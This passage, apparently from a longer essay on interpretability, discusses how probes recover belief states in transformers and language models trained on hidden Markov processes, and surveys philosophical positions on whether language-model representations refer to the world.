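A probe score of 0.6 recovers only a quarter of the gap between a floor of 0.5 and a ceiling of 0.9, but 92% of the gap between a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 0.65. Garg revisits four well-known studies that used probes to argue that models represent geography, the state of an Othello board, truth and the characteristics of their users. When the floor is computed from the input text alone, some of these claims hold, but the text itself largely explains the results behind others. A high score for the Othello board therefore has to be compared with such a floor before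 it counts as evidence that the model worked out the state of the board.

### A switch that nobody can see

In Othello, the moves determine the board completely. The case for a third source of content is clearer when the input gives only partial evidence about the world.

Suppose a hidden switch starts at A or B with equal probability. At each step it shows a symbol, which is 0 with probability 0.9 if the switch is at A and 0.1 if it is at B. It then changes position with probability 0.1. An observer who knows these rules but sees only the symbols has to estimate where the switch is now. Let b be the probability that it is at A. When a 0 appears, Bayes' rule changes b to

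c = 0.9b / (0.9b + 0.1(1 − b))

The switch may then move, so the new value of b is 0.9c + 0.1(1 − c). If b starts at 0.5 and the first symbol is 0, then c is 0.9 and the new b is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. The probability that the next symbol is 0 is 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.756.

| Symbols so far | Probability that the switch is at A | Probability that the next symbol is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.500 |
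| 0 | 0.82 | 0.756 |
| 0, 0 | 0.88 | 0.805 |
| 0, 1 | 0.37 | 0.395 |
| 1, 0 | 0.63 | 0.605 |

Researchers call the probabilities in the middle column belief states, though the term doesn't imply that anything holds an opinion. A belief state summarises the past, because the observer can calculate it from the symbols so far. Somebody who knows only the current value of b can predict all later symbols as well as somebody who has the whole list. A unit with the value 0.82 would therefore carry information about the past, the future and the present position of the switch.

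The symbols limit what any network can represent about the switch. The first symbol reduces the uncertainty about the switch's new position from 1 bit to 0.68, so it carries 0.32 bits. The switch affects the network only through the symbols, so by the data processing inequality, no layer can carry more than that. In Garg's terms, a probe for the switch's actual position after one symbol can reach an R² of at most 0.41, while a probe for the belief state could reach 1.

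A low score for the hidden state can therefore mean that the data contain little information about it. Garg found an example in transformers that estimate an effect from several noisy studies, which differ from one another by an unknown amount. When the data became less informative about that amount, the probe's score for it fell from 0.64 to 0.34. But the highest score the data allowed also fell, from 0.76 to 0.40, so the probe still reached about 85% of it.

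### The same next symbol from different beliefs

For the switch, each belief state gives a different prediction for the next symbol. A network that tracked only that prediction would have all the information in the belief state, so the example can't show whether the network represents the belief state or the prediction.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, describe a process where the two differ. The process cycles through a 0, a 1, and then a random bit. An observer who starts at an unknown point in the cycle has to work out which kind of symbol comes next.

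| Symbols so far | What may come next in the cycle | Next symbol is 0 | The one after is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any of the three, equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0 | The fixed 0 or the fixed 1, equally likely | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0, 1 | Certainly the random bit | 1/2 | 1 |

After 0 and then 1, the observer knows the position in the cycle, because a random 0 would have been followed by the fixed 0. The next symbol is random and the one after it must be 0. After 1 and then 0, the next symbol could be either the fixed 0, followed by a 1, or the fixed 1, followed by a random bit. In all three rows, the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the predictions for the symbol after it differ.

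Shai and colleagues expect a model trained only to predict the next symbol to preserve these differences. Training counts errors at every position, and a distinction that doesn't affect the current prediction may affect the next one. A recurrent network carries forward only its current state, so it provably must preserve such distinctions to predict optimally. They say this is much less obvious for transformers, which can look back at earlier positions and so could recover the distinction later.

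### Belief states in small transformers

Shai and colleagues tested this with hidden Markov models, processes that move at random among hidden states and produce a symbol at each step. The switch is one of these. They trained four-layer transformers on the symbols alone and used linear regression to predict the correct belief state from the residual stream.

Their first process, Mess3, has three hidden states, so a belief about them can be plotted as a point in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one state. The possible beliefs form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller scales. Using the regression, they found a two-dimensional part of the 64-dimensional final layer where the model's activations formed nearly the same pattern. The pattern appeared gradually during training. It remained when they fitted the regression on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest,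 but vanished when they shuffled which belief went with which input.

The fractal is less conclusive than it looks, because Mess3 has the same limitation as the switch. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that Mess3's beliefs and next-symbol probabilities are linearly equivalent, so no linear probe can distinguish them.

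The second process, RRXOR, avoids this problem. It produces two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ, and then starts again. Unit d computes this third bit. An observer can have 36 different beliefs about the process, many of which give the same prediction for the next symbol. Shai and colleagues found that distances between the model's representations of these beliefs closely matched distances between the correct belief states (R² = 0.95), but not distances between next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31).

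However, no single layer contained the whole arrangement. It appeared only when Shai and colleagues joined the activity of all the layers into one vector, which no component of the transformer receives as a whole. Joining the layers also gives the regression more input variables. They note that the last layer doesn't need distinctions that have no effect on the next symbol, so these can disappear before the unembedding. That would move the representation towards the output, but the lost information would be about the more distant future as well as the past.

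They see Othello as a related case. The board determines the probabilities of all future moves, so it serves as a belief state. The residual stream has far too few dimensions to hold a probability for every possible board, so the model would have to compress these probabilities.

### Belief states in large language models

Balcells and colleagues looked for belief states in six open language models, including Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They put sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models into the prompt without training the language models on these processes, so each language model had to infer the rules from the prompt. They had designed 30 of the processes for the study, so those were unlikely to have been in the training data. After 15,000 letters, linear probes recovered the belief states with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the process and language model.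 Probes for shuffled or random beliefs scored very low.

Balcells and colleagues also changed the part of the activity that the probe had identified. The model predicted about as well as it did without interference when they put in the appropriate belief state, but much worse when they put in an unrelated one. The models therefore seem to use at least some of this information. But the researchers had selected processes that the models could predict well, so the results don't show how often language models form such states.

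*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) uses text closer to ordinary language, written by a teacher model under the influence of a hidden variable with eight states. A student model trained on this text encoded a noisy version of the correct belief about the variable. However, R² was only about 0.08 lower for a control model that had seen the eight states equally often. The paper attributes this difference to the student having learned how one state constrains the next. Most of the fit therefore seems to require only recognising the current state from the text.

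### Whether the hidden state adds a third kind of content

When b is 0.82, we can describe it as a summary of the symbols so far, a forecast of later symbols, or an estimate of where the switch is. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) favours the forecast, saying that a transformer must represent a probability density over the entire future of possible token sequences. This differs from output semantics in the strict sense, because the forecast is of what the source will produce, not what the model will write.

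We can't determine from the activity alone that the source is a switch. Shai and colleagues point out that infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same process. A person choosing between two biased coins could produce the same sequences, and a network trained on them could end up with the same weights. The network can learn from the symbols only which pasts lead to which futures. This is the difficulty Newman raised, that knowing a structure isn't enough to identify the things that have it.

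We could also consider the causal history of the training data. If a switch produced the symbols, and the activity helped the network because it matched the switch's position, then under a theory like Shea's the activity could represent the switch. The switch is neither input nor output, although the network had contact with it only through the input. Clancy's premise would then be true of how information reaches the network, but not of what the representation stands for.

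Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022) set a stricter condition in *What does it mean to represent?*, arguing that a system represents a hidden cause only if the system itself could discover that it was wrong. In their view, a feed-forward network (one without loops) that classifies a young face with painted wrinkles as "old" makes no mistake by its own standards, because it has correctly detected wrinkles. Othello-GPT's representation of the board would probably fail this test too, since the board state follows from the moves and nothing the model receives later could contradict it.

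The switch is a harder case. When a 1 follows a 0, the probability of A falls from 0.82 to 0.37. This could be a correction, but the experiments don't show that a model registers its earlier estimate as mistaken rather than calculating a new one. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya also deny that Bayesian inference is enough by itself, because an inferred cause may be only a label for something visible.

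### Whether text-only models refer to the world

Language models raise the same question on a larger scale, because they encounter most of what their training text describes only as text. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) asks how the vectors inside such a model could have meaning apart from the meaning people give them. This problem is a successor to the symbol grounding problem, which concerned the symbols in older AI programs. The paper distinguishes five kinds of grounding (referential, sensorimotor, relational, communicative and epistemic) and argues that the problem is about the referential kind, which connects a representation to what it represents.

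Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, sorts the debate into five positions:

| Position | Defenders |
|---|---|
| Models handle only the forms of words, without meaning | Searle; Bender and Koller |
| Words have meaning through their relations to other words, but don't refer to things | Rapaport; Piantadosi and Hill |
| Words also refer, because the model's internal structure matches the world's | Pavlick; Lyre |
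| Words also refer, because the model belongs to a chain of communication that leads back to things | Cappelen and Dever; Mandelkern and Linzen |
| Words may come to refer when people's feedback trains the model as a chatbot | Butlin; Coelho Mollo |

Søgaard thinks the first two positions differ less than they seem, because it is hard to deny that models have learned how expressions relate to one another. The evidence for the third position is that researchers can align a language model's vectors with those of image models or with recordings of brain activity. Søgaard says this supports at least weak reference, meaning reference to some representation of the world, though perhaps not to the world itself.

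Søgaard answers Newman's objection by pointing out that the measure of distance between a model's vectors is fixed, so not every set of things will match them. This rules out many accidental matches, but it doesn't settle which relation in the world we should compare with distance in the model.

On the fourth position, a chain of communication can connect the word "Paris" to the city whatever the model's vectors look like. Søgaard objects that this makes reference too easy, because a model that had learned only that capital letters often follow full stops would also belong to the chain. Another objection is that a purely external account gives the same content to two models trained on the same text, even though they can learn different things because they start from different random weights.

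Coelho Mollo argues that some models, particularly those trained with human feedback, have the causal and historical connections to the world that reference requires. If people reward true answers, training favours internal states partly because they match the facts. This gives those states something close to the kind of function that Millikan and Shea describe. On this view, neither images nor a body is necessary or sufficient for reference.

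Søgaard argues against the view that only chatbots refer to things by imagining a model that already answers so well that feedback changes none of its weights. The resulting chatbot would refer to things while an identical copy of the original model would not, which Søgaard finds absurd. Anyone who believes that content depends on history already accepts that identical systems can differ in this way, so the example won't persuade them. It does clarify the disagreement, because an investigator who compared the two models' activity would find no difference.

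Søgaard prefers a sixth position, that reference can depend on both internal structure and external connections. Colour words might get their reference mainly from how the model arranges colours, and proper names mainly from the chain of people who have used them. The answer could then vary between representations in the same network.
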